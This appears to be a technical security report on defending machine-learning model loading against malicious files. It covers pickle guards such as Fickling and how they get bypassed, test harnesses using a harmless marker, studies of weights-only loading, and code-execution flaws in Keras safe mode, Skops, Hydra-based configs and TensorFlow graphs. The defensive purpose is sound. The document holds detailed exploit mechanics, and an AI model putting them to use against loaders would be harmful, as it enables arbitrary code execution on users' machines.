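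An overriding method that doesn't call its parent's version bypasses the guard's check, even if the guard replaced the parent class before the library defined its subclass. PyTorch's package unpickler does this, finding every name through a separate importer object. The standard method never runs, so the audit event doesn't occur either.

Bypassing the guard in this way isn't always dangerous. NLTK, a library for processing text, defines a subclass of `pickle.Unpickler` that refuses every class and function. If the guard starts too late, this subclass still inherits from Python's original class, but its own rule is stricter than any allowlist for models.

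Someone who finds such a subclass in a library should read its `find_class` method. If the method neither calls the parent's method nor has a strict list of its own, the guard has to intervene at the library's loading function, for example by scanning the file before the function starts.

### Child processes

Programs often start extra processes to share work, and these may load models or data files. Each process has its own copy of the `pickle` module, so whether a patch in the parent also applies in the child depends on how the child starts.

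With fork, the operating system copies the parent process's memory to the child, including any functions the guard has replaced. With spawn, Python starts a fresh interpreter in which `pickle` has its original functions. With forkserver, Python starts one fresh interpreter as a server and forks the children from it, so they don't inherit the parent's patches either.

Python 3.14, released in October 2025, changed the default start method for child processes on Linux from fork to forkserver, while macOS and Windows use spawn. Upgrading to Python 3.14 on Linux can therefore leave a program's child processes unguarded, with no change to the program and no error message.

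The new methods normally run the program's main script again in the child, except for the part under `if __name__ == "__main__":`. Whether the child installs the guard therefore depends on where the guard appears in the script.

```python
import fickling
fickling.hook.activate_safe_ml_environment()    # runs in parent and children

import torch

def main():
    ...                                         # a guard here would miss the children

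if __name__ == "__main__":
    main()                                      # runs only in the parent
```

This placement doesn't help in an interactive session such as a notebook, where Python usually has no script to run again. It also doesn't help with joblib's own parallel processing, because by default joblib starts its worker processes through loky, a library that doesn't run the main script in them.

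For these cases, most tools let the caller name a function that each worker runs before its first task, and that function can install the guard. The argument is `initializer` in Python's `multiprocessing.Pool` and `worker_init_fn` in PyTorch's `DataLoader`, which feeds training data to a model. The function should be in a file that doesn't import PyTorch or other libraries that use pickle, because the worker has to import that file before it can call the function.

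A Python program started through `subprocess` also gets a fresh interpreter, and nothing from the parent's script runs in it. The simplest way to guard every kind of child process is a startup file such as `sitecustomize`, which works if the child uses the same Python installation and starts without the `-S` option.

### Guards that stop too early

A guard in a context manager protects the loads that happen inside its `with` block, but some libraries do part of the loading later. For example, `numpy.load` opens an `.npz` file, which can hold several arrays, without reading the arrays. NumPy reads each one when the program accesses it.

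```python
with fickling.check_safety():
    archive = numpy.load("weights.npz", allow_pickle=True)

weights = archive["layer1"]      # NumPy may run a pickle here, without the guard
```

Even when a program calls `numpy.load` inside the guarded block, the pickles may not run until the block has ended. Writing `dict(numpy.load(...))` inside the block fixes this because it makes NumPy read all the arrays immediately. The same problem can occur with any library that returns a model before it has finished loading it.

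Leaving a context manager's block can also affect a guard that was already on. According to its PyPI page, Fickling 0.1.13 restores such a guard, but the instructions for 0.1.11, preserved by CERN, don't mention this. Anyone who uses a context manager alongside a permanent guard on an older version should test whether the permanent guard is still on after the block.

Early binding can have the opposite effect here, leaving some loads guarded after the block ends. If a program first imports a library inside the block, the library may copy the guarded function and keep it. Whether a load is guarded then depends on where the program first imported the library that performs it. Importing all libraries in a fixed order at the start avoids this.

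Developers can also turn off Fickling's enforcing hook with `deactivate_safe_ml_environment()`, which removes the protection for the whole process. A developer may do this to load one difficult file and forget to turn the hook back on, or an error during the load may skip the line that does so. It is safer to allow the extra names or load the file in a separate process.

### Testing every path with a harmless marker

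Reading source code shows which functions a library used in one version. A later version may use others, so anyone running a guard also needs a repeatable test. The simplest is to try loading a harmless marker object through every path and record whether the guard stops it.

The marker needs its own small module, here called `guard_marker.py`.

```python
calls = []

def mark():
    calls.append("ran")

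class Marker:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return mark, ()
```

When someone saves a `Marker`, pickle writes an instruction to import and call `mark`. Loading the file runs that call, which only adds a word to a list. Since `guard_marker.mark` isn't on any allowlist, an enforcing hook should refuse it.

A guard that relies on a denylist may correctly accept the marker, so it needs a marker that harmlessly uses a name on the denylist. Fickling's PyPI page has a suitable example, which calls `eval` on a list of four numbers. The stand-in from the March advisory also works.

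The tester first saves a marker in each format the program accepts. For PyTorch, these are the ZIP format and the five-pickle format, which `torch.save` writes if the caller passes `_use_new_zipfile_serialization=False`. For joblib, the tester saves both a plain marker and a NumPy array that contains one, because joblib reads them with different unpicklers. The tester then lists the loading paths.

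```python
PATHS = {
    "pickle.load":   lambda: pickle.load(open("marker.pkl", "rb")),
    "pickle.loads":  lambda: pickle.loads(open("marker.pkl", "rb").read()),
    "torch, ZIP":    lambda: torch.load("zip.pt", weights_only=False),
    "torch, older":  lambda: torch.load("older.pt", weights_only=False),
    "joblib":        lambda: joblib.load("marker.joblib"),
    "joblib, array": lambda: joblib.load("array.joblib"),
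    "numpy":         lambda: numpy.load("array.npy", allow_pickle=True),
    "pandas":        lambda: pandas.read_pickle("marker.pkl"),
}

def try_path(load):
    guard_marker.calls.clear()
    try:
        load()
        result = "loaded"
    except Exception as error:
        result = f"{type(error).__name__}: {error}"
    return "MARKER RAN" if guard_marker.calls else result
```

A real list should also include the `_pickle` functions, the slow unpickler, pandas' second attempt at loading, and the function that the program itself uses to load models. The last matters most because it may call a library that nobody thought to list.

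The tester should first run everything without the guard and check that every path reports `MARKER RAN`. If a path doesn't, its file or options are wrong, and a later refusal on that path wouldn't show that the guard works. The PyTorch lines set `weights_only=False` because, with the default setting, PyTorch itself would reject the marker, and the path would seem guarded even if the guard were missing. It makes sense to test the default setting separately, to confirm that weights-only loading is still on.

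The second run uses a new process that starts the guard exactly as the real program does. If the test file imports the libraries in a different order from the program, the test may miss an early-binding problem or report one that the program doesn't have.

Each path should now end with the guard's own error naming `guard_marker`. If the error names something else, the guard stopped at an earlier import, before reaching the marker. This is likely with the array files, which also import NumPy functions. The tester can permit those names and try again.

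The same paths also need testing in each kind of child process the program uses, and after any `with` block that changes the guard. A test in a child process has to send its result back to the parent, because the marker's list in the parent won't change.

An audit hook that only keeps a record can help find loading functions that nobody knew to put on the list of paths. While the program does its normal work with harmless models, the hook records every `pickle.find_class` event and the code that caused it, and the guard records every name it checks. An import that appears only in the hook's record came from a load that bypassed the guard. A scan-then-load hook doesn't check names one at a time, so the tester can compare loads instead. This method misses PyTorch packages and any other load whose unpickler finds names in its own way, so it doesn't replace a search of the source code.

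Upgrades are the main reason to repeat the test. Before upgrading Python, the guard or any library that loads files, the team should run the test on the current versions and save the results, then install the new versions on a separate machine and run it again there. If a path that previously ended in a refusal now reports `MARKER RAN`, the team should delay the upgrade until the guard covers that path.

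## Keeping legitimate models and programs working

A runtime guard may refuse a harmless model because its policy's list of allowed names omits one the file needs. It may also interfere with code unrelated to models, because it patches functions that the whole program shares. Changing the list or the file fixes the first problem, but the second requires changing the guard itself. In either case, a user in a hurry may switch the guard off.

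### How many harmless models fail to load

Kellas and colleagues first estimated how often PyTorch's weights-only loading would refuse popular models. They took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that stored models only in pickle format, listed the callables in each file with Fickling, and compared them with the callables PyTorch allows by default. The files of 74 repositories failed to download or could not be traced. Of the remaining 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that weights-only loading would refuse. People downloaded those 219 a total of 79.6 million times in the last month of the survey.

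Only 36 callables caused all these refusals, and the most common were a few from NumPy and from Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. Reviewing a handful of names would therefore probably help many users, though a model that needs several missing names loads only when all of them are on the list.

The researchers also tried loading 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. They counted a load under PickleBall as successful only if the model then performed a task and gave the same result as after an ordinary load.

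| Library | Models tested | Loaded with weights-only | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence_transformers (text comparison) | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| flair (text analysis) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (speech) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (image recognition) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (image recognition) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech synthesis) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Ten other libraries | 73 | 73 | 73 |
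| **All** | **252** | **157 (62.3%)** | **201 (79.8%)** |

Weights-only loading accepted either all of a library's models or none of them. It accepted those from the 12 libraries whose models import only three to five callables. Models from the other four libraries contain many of the library's own classes, which PyTorch's allowlist doesn't include. The overall acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide for any one team. A company that uses only sentence_transformers may never see a refusal, while one that uses YOLOv11 will see one every time it loads a YOLOv11 model.

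This also helps explain why weights-only loading refused 38% of the models here but affected only 15% of the repositories in the survey. The researchers chose the 16 libraries partly because each has its own model class, and YOLOv11 alone supplied a fifth of the models. For the most popular pickle-only repositories, the survey gives the better estimate, although it compared names without loading any models.

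ModelScan flagged 16 of the same 252 models, far fewer than either restricted loader refused.

### Why PickleBall refused harmless models

Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 came from inconsistent module names in model files for the two YOLO libraries. PickleBall's policy for YOLOv5 permits `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but some files refer to the same class as `models.common.Conv`. This can happen when the person who saved the model ran the code from inside the library's folder, where Python imports the module under a shorter name.

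A reviewer can add the shorter name after checking that it refers to the same class. But `models` is a common folder name, so on another computer it could refer to different code, perhaps Python files that came with the download. It is safer to have the guard translate the short name into the full one, so that the import always goes to the installed library.

Four models, one in flair and three in PyAnnote, failed to load because of attributes that someone had added after creating the model, which the class definition doesn't mention. PickleBall's stub objects usually get around this problem, and 12 flair models loaded despite it, but these four used one of the missing objects while loading.

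Another PyAnnote model needed a callable from an older version of the library. The current version still contains a placeholder for it, with a comment about compatibility, but nothing else in the library refers to it, so PickleBall left it out.

The last two failures were in MeloTTS, whose models all loaded under weights-only. PickleBall also loaded them, but while the models were running, the library loaded a second pickle that needed a callable the policy didn't allow. A test that stops once the model has loaded would miss these failures.

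If the program needs only a model's weights, someone can convert the file instead of permitting the extra names. They load the old file once, on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data, and save its state dict.

```python
model = torch.load("old.pt", weights_only=False)    # isolated machine only
torch.save(model.state_dict(), "weights.pt")
```

The real program then creates the model from the library's code and loads `weights.pt` in weights-only mode. This mode is still necessary because, if the old file was malicious, its code ran on the isolated machine and could have written anything into `weights.pt`. Conversion also discards anything outside the state dict, such as class labels or settings, which someone may have to supply separately.

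### PyTorch's change of default

PyTorch's developers faced the same problem on a much larger scale when they made weights-only loading the default. They added warnings to `torch.load` in version 2.4 and changed the default in 2.6. In November 2024, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the new default was already in the nightly test builds, and cited an attack in which an intern at the technology company ByteDance had planted code in model checkpoints (saved states of a model in training).

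According to the announcement, state dicts of ordinary tensors would load as before, but files containing complete model objects would fail. Users whose files contained NumPy arrays or special tensor types would have to permit the names given in the error messages, one at a time. PyTorch's release post described the change as an important security improvement that breaks compatibility with older code.

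In the PyTorch forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user could not load a model because it needed `numpy.core.multiarray._reconstruct`, the function that rebuilds NumPy arrays, which was not permitted. According to the error message, the user could either set `weights_only=False`, which would probably work but could let the file run any code, or permit the function.

The second solution can take several attempts, because PyTorch's list of missing names may leave out NumPy's number types. According to PyTorch's notes, the name to add depends on the NumPy version. For 32-bit floats, it is `type(np.dtype(np.float32))` before NumPy 1.25 and `np.dtypes.Float32DType` from 1.25 on. A list that works on a developer's laptop can therefore fail on a server with a different NumPy version.

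Several libraries apply the first solution for all their users. flair's loading function explicitly turns off weights-only loading, so its models still load for people who have upgraded PyTorch. A Hugging Face copy of the source code for Ultralytics, the library behind YOLOv11, contains a wrapper around `torch.load` that sets `weights_only=False` whenever the caller gives no value. According to its documentation, the wrapper is meant to avoid warnings.

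Software packagers made similar changes. A copy of the nixpkgs software collection at ORNL, a US national laboratory, includes a patch that turns the mode off in mmengine, a library for training vision models. fizz.buzz's *python3Packages.torchsnapshot* records a one-line edit that does the same for torchsnapshot, a tool for saving checkpoints.

For these maintainers' users, existing files would otherwise have stopped loading. Together, the 51 YOLOv11 models import 63 different callables, most of which someone would have had to review. PyTorch itself recommends `weights_only=False` for old files that contain complete models.

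Upgrading to PyTorch 2.6, though, adds no protection against a malicious file loaded through such a library. Users may think it does, because they have read that the default is now safe and they see no warning. The Ultralytics wrapper could also affect calls made outside the library. It keeps the original `torch.load` under another name to avoid endless recursion, a precaution that matters if the wrapper replaces `torch.load` itself. If it does, every other call in the program that relies on the default also loses the restriction.

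Other projects kept weights-only loading on. GeoWatch, a library for analysing satellite images, has a function that adds common classes to PyTorch's allowlist, which its documentation calls a stopgap. ONNX Runtime's developers turned on weights-only loading in their own scripts for this program, which runs trained models, including a script that resumes training from a checkpoint (*Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*). However, their wrapper falls back to ordinary loading if PyTorch is too old to support the `weights_only` argument (*Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*). It would be better to stop with an error when the files come from strangers.

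To find where a program loads models without weights-only mode, a team can search its own code and the installed libraries for `weights_only` next to `False`. The announcement also recommends TorchFix, a tool that finds calls that don't set `weights_only` explicitly. Running the program's tests with `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` set to 1 then shows which models load only with the mode off. An enforcing hook can still protect those loads, because `torch.load` uses Python's unpickler when the mode is off.

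### Code that expects the original functions

A hook that replaces pickle's functions must behave like the originals, including in ways its author may never have used. For example, Fickling replaces pickle's `load` and `loads` with its own, as the patch in OSV's *GHSA-wccx-j62j-r448* shows, so any options a library passes to pickle go to Fickling's functions first.

`pickle.load` accepts several optional arguments, including `encoding`, which controls how it reads text saved by Python 2. PyTorch passes `encoding` to every ordinary unpickler it creates, so a replacement class that accepts only a file would make all those loads fail with a `TypeError`. If the replacement accepts `encoding` but ignores it, the fault is harder to diagnose, because old files may load with garbled text. The short guards in this report avoid both problems by accepting `**options` and passing them all to the original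 class.

The input's type can also break a hook that scans before loading. `pickle.loads` accepts any object that exposes raw bytes, and Python's `multiprocessing` module often passes it a `memoryview`, which refers to existing memory without copying it. `pickletools.genops`, which many scanners depend on, recognises only `bytes` and `bytearray` and treats anything else as an open file. The hook will therefore crash on a harmless message if it passes `genops` a `memoryview` without first converting it with `bytes(data)`.

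If a guard has replaced `pickle.Unpickler` with a function that returns an unpickler, direct calls still work. But `torch.load` fails because it tries to define a subclass of `pickle.Unpickler`, and a class can't inherit from a function.

Even a proper class can fail if it loads the file too early or hands the load to another unpickler. PyTorch creates its unpickler, assigns it a `persistent_load` function that finds the weights stored outside the pickle, and then starts the load. A guard that loads the file in its constructor runs before this function is assigned. One that checks the bytes and passes them to `pickle.loads` loses the function. An enforcing hook that inherits from the original class and overrides only `find_class` avoids both problems.

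Python's unpickler only reads forwards, so it can load a model from a stream that can't rewind, such as a network connection or a pipe. A hook that scans the file, rewinds it and then loads it will fail on these streams. Reading everything into memory first can be worse, because the read may not finish until the sender closes the connection. If the sender is waiting for a reply, both programs hang.

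PyTorch's loader needs a file that it can rewind, and the advice in its source code for other kinds of stream is to copy the data into memory first. Streams that can't be rewound are therefore mostly a problem for code that calls `pickle.load` directly. A hook can handle them by recording the bytes as `genops` reads them, since `genops` stops at the end of one pickle.

```python
class Recorder:
    def __init__(self, stream):
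        self.stream = stream
        self.seen = bytearray()

    def read(self, size):
        return self.keep(self.stream.read(size))

    def readline(self):
        return self.keep(self.stream.readline())

    def keep(self, part):
        self.seen += part
        return part

recorder = Recorder(connection_file)
instructions = list(pickletools.genops(recorder))
```

The hook analyses the instructions and, if they pass, gives `bytes(recorder.seen)` to the original `pickle.loads`. Any data after the pickle stays in the stream for the next read. This approach is slow for large pickles, and the hook needs a size limit so that a sender can't fill the computer's memory. An enforcing hook needs none of this because it checks names during the one ordinary read.

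Besides leaving loads unguarded, a temporary patch can interfere with harmless work in other threads. If one thread enters a guarded block to load a model while another reads the program's own cache, the guard may block that read. The error occurs only when the two operations overlap, so it is hard to reproduce.

PyTorch handles a similar problem by storing some of its settings separately for each thread, including one that leaves the weights out when saving a file. A guard can do the same by staying installed permanently and keeping a separate set of extra names for each thread.

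```python
import threading

local = threading.local()

class GuardedUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        extra = getattr(local, "extra", frozenset())
        if (module, name) not in PERMITTED | extra:
            raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} refused")
        return super().find_class(module, name)
```

A thread sets `local.extra` before a load that needs it and clears it afterwards, even if the load fails. Other threads keep the strict list. Asynchronous programs run many tasks in one thread, so they need Python's `contextvars` module instead.

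Like a guard, other code in a program may replace functions. Ultralytics, for example, replaces Pillow's function for opening images to add support for another file type. If a library wraps `torch.load` in the same way after the guard has started, the guard receives any arguments the wrapper adds. If the wrapper adds `weights_only=False`, a guard that refuses every call with that setting would refuse the load even though the calling code didn't set it.

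### Pickle traffic between processes

Python programs also use pickle to send work from one process to another. A message containing only numbers and text imports nothing, so an enforcing hook lets it through. But when a program uses a pool of worker processes to run a function, the message names that function, and an allowlist written for models won't include it.

A runtime guard can make a program hang without an error in its main process. In Python's source, a worker in a `multiprocessing` pool handles only closed-connection and operating-system errors while reading its next task. If the guard raises `UnpicklingError` there, the worker exits. The pool starts a replacement, but the task is lost, and the main process may wait forever for its result.

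Whether a guard affects `multiprocessing` messages can depend on import order. `multiprocessing` copies `pickle.loads` when Python imports its message-handling code, so a guard that starts later doesn't affect these messages. Starting the guard first, which is the right order for guarding model loading, applies its policy to these messages too.

The program's author can add a few named functions from the program's own code to an allowlist, but this doesn't work for cloudpickle, which parallel-computing tools use to send functions with no importable name between processes. Cloudpickle sends these functions as compiled Python code, which Python's standard unpickler reads back. To accept them, the allowlist would have to permit the callables that turn compiled code into functions, and a malicious model could use the same callables.

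The better solution is to keep model loading separate from `multiprocessing`. A separate process can load the models under a strict guard and exchange only arrays and plain text with the rest of the program. If that is too large a change, the guard can cover only the functions that load models, though every model-loading path then needs its own test. For messages that must remain in pickle, Python's documentation suggests signing them with the `hmac` module so that the receiver can detect tampering. Signing protects the messages only if the attacker has neither the signing key nor control of a process that uses it.

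### What the checks cost in time

PickleBall slowed loading by a median of 1.75%, or 0.42 milliseconds per load, and by an average of 2.62%. Kellas and colleagues timed only the pickle-loading function and averaged three runs after a warm-up.

The researchers compared PickleBall's speed with that of the pure-Python unpickler and did not measure how much slower it is than the fast C version that most programs use. The slowdown is likely to matter most for a pickle of a million small objects. PyTorch's weights-only unpickler also derives from the pure-Python version, according to a comment in Debian's copy of the source.

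An enforcing hook that inherits from the C unpickler should slow loading less, because Python code runs only when the file imports something. A scan-then-load hook slows it more, since it has to read and analyse all the instructions before loading begins. A team can measure the slowdown by timing its own models with and without the guard.

### Introducing a guard in stages

PyTorch's developers warned users for two releases before they changed the default. A team can introduce a guard in the same gradual way, first logging what it would refuse, then reviewing the logged names, adding the legitimate ones to the list of allowed names, and finally enforcing the list.

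**Log.** The guard checks every import but lets the load continue, as in this version of `find_class`.

```python
def find_class(self, module, name):
    if (module, name) not in PERMITTED:
        log.warning("not permitted: %s.%s", module, name, stack_info=True)
        if ENFORCE:
            raise pickle.UnpicklingError(f"{module}.{name} refused")
    return super().find_class(module, name)
```

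Logging gives the complete list of missing names from one load, whereas an enforcing guard stops at the first one. The log should include the model's name and a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. With `stack_info=True`, the log also records which code triggered the load, which helps separate models from other traffic.

The guard blocks nothing at this stage, so a malicious model would run. The team should therefore log only with models already in use and keep new downloads on an isolated machine. For PyTorch files, `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` gives a preliminary list without loading the model. A program that uses Fickling's scan-then-load hook can save the report in each `UnsafeFileError`'s `info` attribute, according to PyPI, but the hook will already have refused the file.

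The logging period has to be long enough to cover rare jobs, such as monthly retraining or restoring an old model from a backup. The models should also perform real tasks during this period, because some libraries load another pickle only when a model is used.

Each logged name needs an explanation before anyone permits it. It may be a class the model needs, an old name for a permitted class, or part of a message between processes. Only the first two kinds belong on the models' list, and only after someone has read the code behind them. A name that nobody can explain may be a sign of an attack, so the file should stay out of use until someone can explain it.

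The team extends the allowlist with the approved names, converts the files that can work without them, and moves other uses of pickle outside the guard's scope. It then repeats the logging with the new list. If harmless models still produce warnings, it is too early to enforce the list.

**Enforce.** The team turns on refusals in one service first, preferably one that can keep using its current model if a new one fails to load. The error message should include a contact for questions about refused models. If it instead explains how to disable the guard, some users will disable it, as happened with `weights_only=False`. For an urgent exception, the team can load the file in a separate process with a longer allowlist.

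The list will need changes after that, because libraries rename and add classes. When FlagEmbedding, one of the 16 libraries in the PickleBall study, was updated, Kellas and colleagues generated a new policy for it. Of all the names in the old and new policies, 90% appeared in both, and the same models still loaded. Other updates may cause more problems, so the team should keep a sample of its harmless models and load them under the guard before upgrading PyTorch, NumPy or any library that defines a model.

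## Attacks that a guard on pickle does not see

A guard on pickle acts when an unpickler in the same process looks up a module and an object by name. An attacker who can run code without that lookup bypasses the guard, however good its allowlist is. The download may include Python source files that the program imports, or a file in another format whose loader finds functions in its own way. Some models cause harm only when the program uses them, and others exploit faults in the compiled code that reads their numerical data.

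Altered weights are a separate threat. An attacker can train a model to give wrong answers whenever an input contains a certain mark, and loading that model runs no unwanted code. Detecting such a change requires testing the model's answers, which none of the tools described here do.

### Python code from the model's repository

Some models have a structure that no library includes yet, so their publishers supply Python files that build it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs those files if the caller allows it:

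```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("some-lab/new-model", trust_remote_code=True)
```

The library downloads files with names such as `modeling_newmodel.py`, and Python imports them like any other module, with all the permissions of the program. Storing the weights in SafeTensors format does not prevent this. Similarly, PyTorch Hub's `torch.hub.load` downloads a repository from GitHub and runs its `hubconf.py` file. A pickle guard checks nothing here unless the downloaded code loads a pickle, and that code could remove the guard first.

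In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted the repositories on five model-sharing sites that contain such code, identifying them by a `custom_code` tag or by the file names that the loading libraries expect. They found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.7%), 6,165 of 192,556 on OpenCSG (3.2%), 3,193 of 68,736 on ModelScope (4.6%), and all of those on OpenMMLab (16) and PyTorch Hub (26). These counts may be somewhat high, because a matching file name doesn't prove that a model needs the code. However, they measure repositories rather than downloads, and 64% of the Hugging Face repositories with such code held text-generation models, so a team that works with new language models will probably encounter the flag in more than 1.7% of the models it loads.

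The researchers then followed the calls from each entry point to find which of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories could run during loading. They checked the resulting 67,009 files with three tools that scan for weak code and one, YARA, that scans for signs of malware. The tool Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which are rarely dangerous. YARA matched 7.0% of those repositories, mostly because of a signature for a 3D-graphics file format. The study therefore shows how much unreviewed code people run, but gives no clear evidence that much of it is malicious.

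Siddiq and colleagues also tried picklescan, ModelScan and ClamAV, and none of them reported anything in the code that runs during loading. These tools mainly inspect model files, so a clean result is little evidence that the source code next to the model is safe. None of the five sites ran custom code in a sandbox, which limits what code can reach.

Many users misunderstand the flag. In about 600 online discussions that the researchers read, some developers thought it only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a revision, meaning a fixed version of the repository. A program should leave the flag off by default. If a model needs it, someone should read the files and then pass the exact commit they read as the `revision` argument, so that the program doesn't load any changes the publisher makes later.

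### Keras's safe mode

A JSON file contains only text and numbers, and reading it doesn't run code. But if a loader imports and calls a function named in the file, an attacker can use the file to run code, just as with a pickle.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as a ZIP archive with the extension `.keras`. Its `config.json` file lists the layers and their settings. Most layers are built-in Keras classes, but a Lambda layer wraps a function written by the model's author. Keras stores that function as compiled Python code in a format called marshal, which the unpickler never reads. The library's safe mode, on by default, blocks such layers. With it off, loading a model could run any code, according to Keras' *Whole model saving & loading*.

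*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) compares the saving formats of five frameworks: Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Formats that hold only weights reduce the attack surface, but the user then has to get the model's code elsewhere and trust it. Most formats that hold a complete model also allow arbitrary code to run. XGBoost's JSON format avoids this because XGBoost models all have the same kind of structure, and ONNX limits a model to a set of predefined operations. The paper also compares five model-sharing sites, of which only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads.

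Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, were both presented as secure ways to load complete models. Researchers read the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code while loading.

| Library | Cause | Fixed in | Does the attack need a pickle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | `config.json` could name any Python function as a layer | 3.9 | No |
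| Keras | A Lambda layer could call Keras's own functions, including one that turns safe mode off | 3.11.0 | No |
| Keras | The loader ignored safe mode for files in the older HDF5 format | 3.11.3 | No |
| Skops | The check covered an object's type but not the attribute the file asked for | 0.12.0 | No |
| Skops | The check covered a module name that the loader then ignored | 0.12.0 | No |
| Skops | The function for writing model descriptions used `joblib.load` on any file that wasn't a ZIP archive | 0.13.0 | Yes |

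Keras's developers fixed the first flaw with an allowlist of modules, most of them Keras's own. The second flaw let attackers get around that list by misusing permitted functions, which is also the main worry about allowlists for pickle. The next fix accepted only objects of a type that Keras is meant to save, and blocked several internal functions by name.

The third flaw was easy to exploit because Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` for files in the older HDF5 format, without warning the user. Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability and told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to HDF5 files, but in September 2026 their documentation still said that the setting applied only to the newer format.

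GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists a later flaw in Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, where a layer that wraps a PyTorch model could run code despite safe mode. A guard that covers `torch.load` may help against this flaw, because the layer's data is a PyTorch pickle. It wouldn't help against several others, in which loading a model can expose private files without running any code. One type of layer accepts a path or web address for its vocabulary, so a model could make the program open a local file or contact a server inside the company's network. HDF5 weight files can also contain links to other files on the computer, and the contents of those files are then loaded into the model's tensors. Safe mode checks how Keras rebuilds objects but not how it reads weights. The first fix for these links missed a related HDF5 feature, which remained exploitable up to version 3.13.2.

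A team that accepts Keras files from strangers should keep the library up to date and leave safe mode on, but should not rely on safe mode alone.

### Skops and the user's approval

A `.skops` file is a ZIP archive containing a JSON description of the model. The loader rebuilds one part of the model from each entry, such as an object, a function or a method. Skops trusts certain types by default and refuses to load the rest until the user approves them.

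```python
import skops.io as sio

unknown = sio.get_untrusted_types(file="model.skops")
print(unknown)                               # someone reads this list
model = sio.load("model.skops", trusted=unknown)
```

This works like reviewing a request to add a name to an allowlist. If nobody reads the list of requests printed from the file, the last line approves them all.

Before version 0.12.0, Skops could run something other than what the user had approved, even if the user read the list carefully. In the flaw involving attributes, the list could show a harmless type such as `int` while the loader followed a chain of attributes to Python's built-in functions. In the flaw involving module names, the file could show the user a trustworthy-looking module, but the loader always took the function from Python's `operator` module. The fixes make the loader check that the names match what it will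 use. They also add the requested attributes to the list.

The researchers uploaded their attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. No scanner on the site supported the `.skops` format. Protect AI's scanner nevertheless reported "No issue" for the two attacks on the Skops loader, JFrog's reported "not a model", and the site labelled both files "Safe". It labelled a harmless Keras model with a Lambda layer "Unsafe". Hugging Face and its partners may have changed their scanners since then, but anyone who relies on a label should check whether the scanner can read the format.

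### How labels affect users

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them that the study was about security. The results cover only the 53 of 62 respondents who had loaded or shared models. The researchers showed them short pieces of loading code and asked them to rate how comfortable they would be running each one, from 1 to 10.

| Code shown | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code |
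|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

Feeling safer with a protection turned on is reasonable, since both settings block some attacks. The drop from 44 worried people to 8 is harder to justify, given the flaws in the table above. Half of those 8 worked mainly in cybersecurity, compared with 9 of all 53. Thirty-nine of the 53 (74%) said they would be more comfortable if they got a model from a site with scanners, such as Hugging Face.

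The name "safe mode" may explain why the Keras setting had the larger effect. The survey can't confirm this, because the weights-only question also told people that they would need to get the model's code elsewhere, which may have worried them. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages don't describe machine-learning workers in general.

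### Functions named in a model's metadata

Even a program that accepts only SafeTensors files can run an attacker's code if it uses the text stored alongside the weights to choose what to execute. In January 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks described this flaw in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three used Hydra, a configuration library whose `instantiate` function reads the name of a class from a settings file and creates an object of that class.

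The libraries needed `instantiate` only to build their own classes, but it accepts any callable, including Python's `exec`, and passes it the arguments in the file. Uni2TS and FlexTok store weights only in SafeTensors format. The attack text went into a `config.json` file beside the weights or, for FlexTok, into the metadata in the SafeTensors header.

All three libraries now have allowlists. NeMo's, added in version 2.3.2, first checks that the object's name begins with the name of an approved package. A module in an approved package may itself have imported something dangerous, so NeMo then imports the object and checks its real type or the module it came from. Hydra's own developers wrote a denylist instead. It compares names exactly, so an attacker can avoid it by reaching the same function under another name. They warn users in the documentation not to rely on it alone.

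By December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had found no real attacks of this kind, but it had counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Cherny (2026) reports in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* that NeMo has had another flaw that let a malicious model run code. Anyone protecting a program therefore has to find out what each model library does with its configuration files, as well as how it loads weights.

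### Attacks that start when the model runs

A pickle with a delayed attack still has to import the harmful function while loading, so an enforcing hook can refuse the import. Other formats don't need such an import. A TensorFlow SavedModel, for example, is a graph of operations that a separate engine carries out during inference, when the model processes an input. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published attacks called TensorAbuse that use only TensorFlow's legitimate operations for handling files and sending data over a network.

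A `.keras` file could also bring in such a graph. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), the `TFSMLayer` layer in Keras 3.13.0 loaded an external SavedModel even with safe mode on. The attacker's operations ran when the program used the model, so a security test that only loaded the file would have missed them. OSV links to a change that fixes the flaw.

### Memory errors and oversized data

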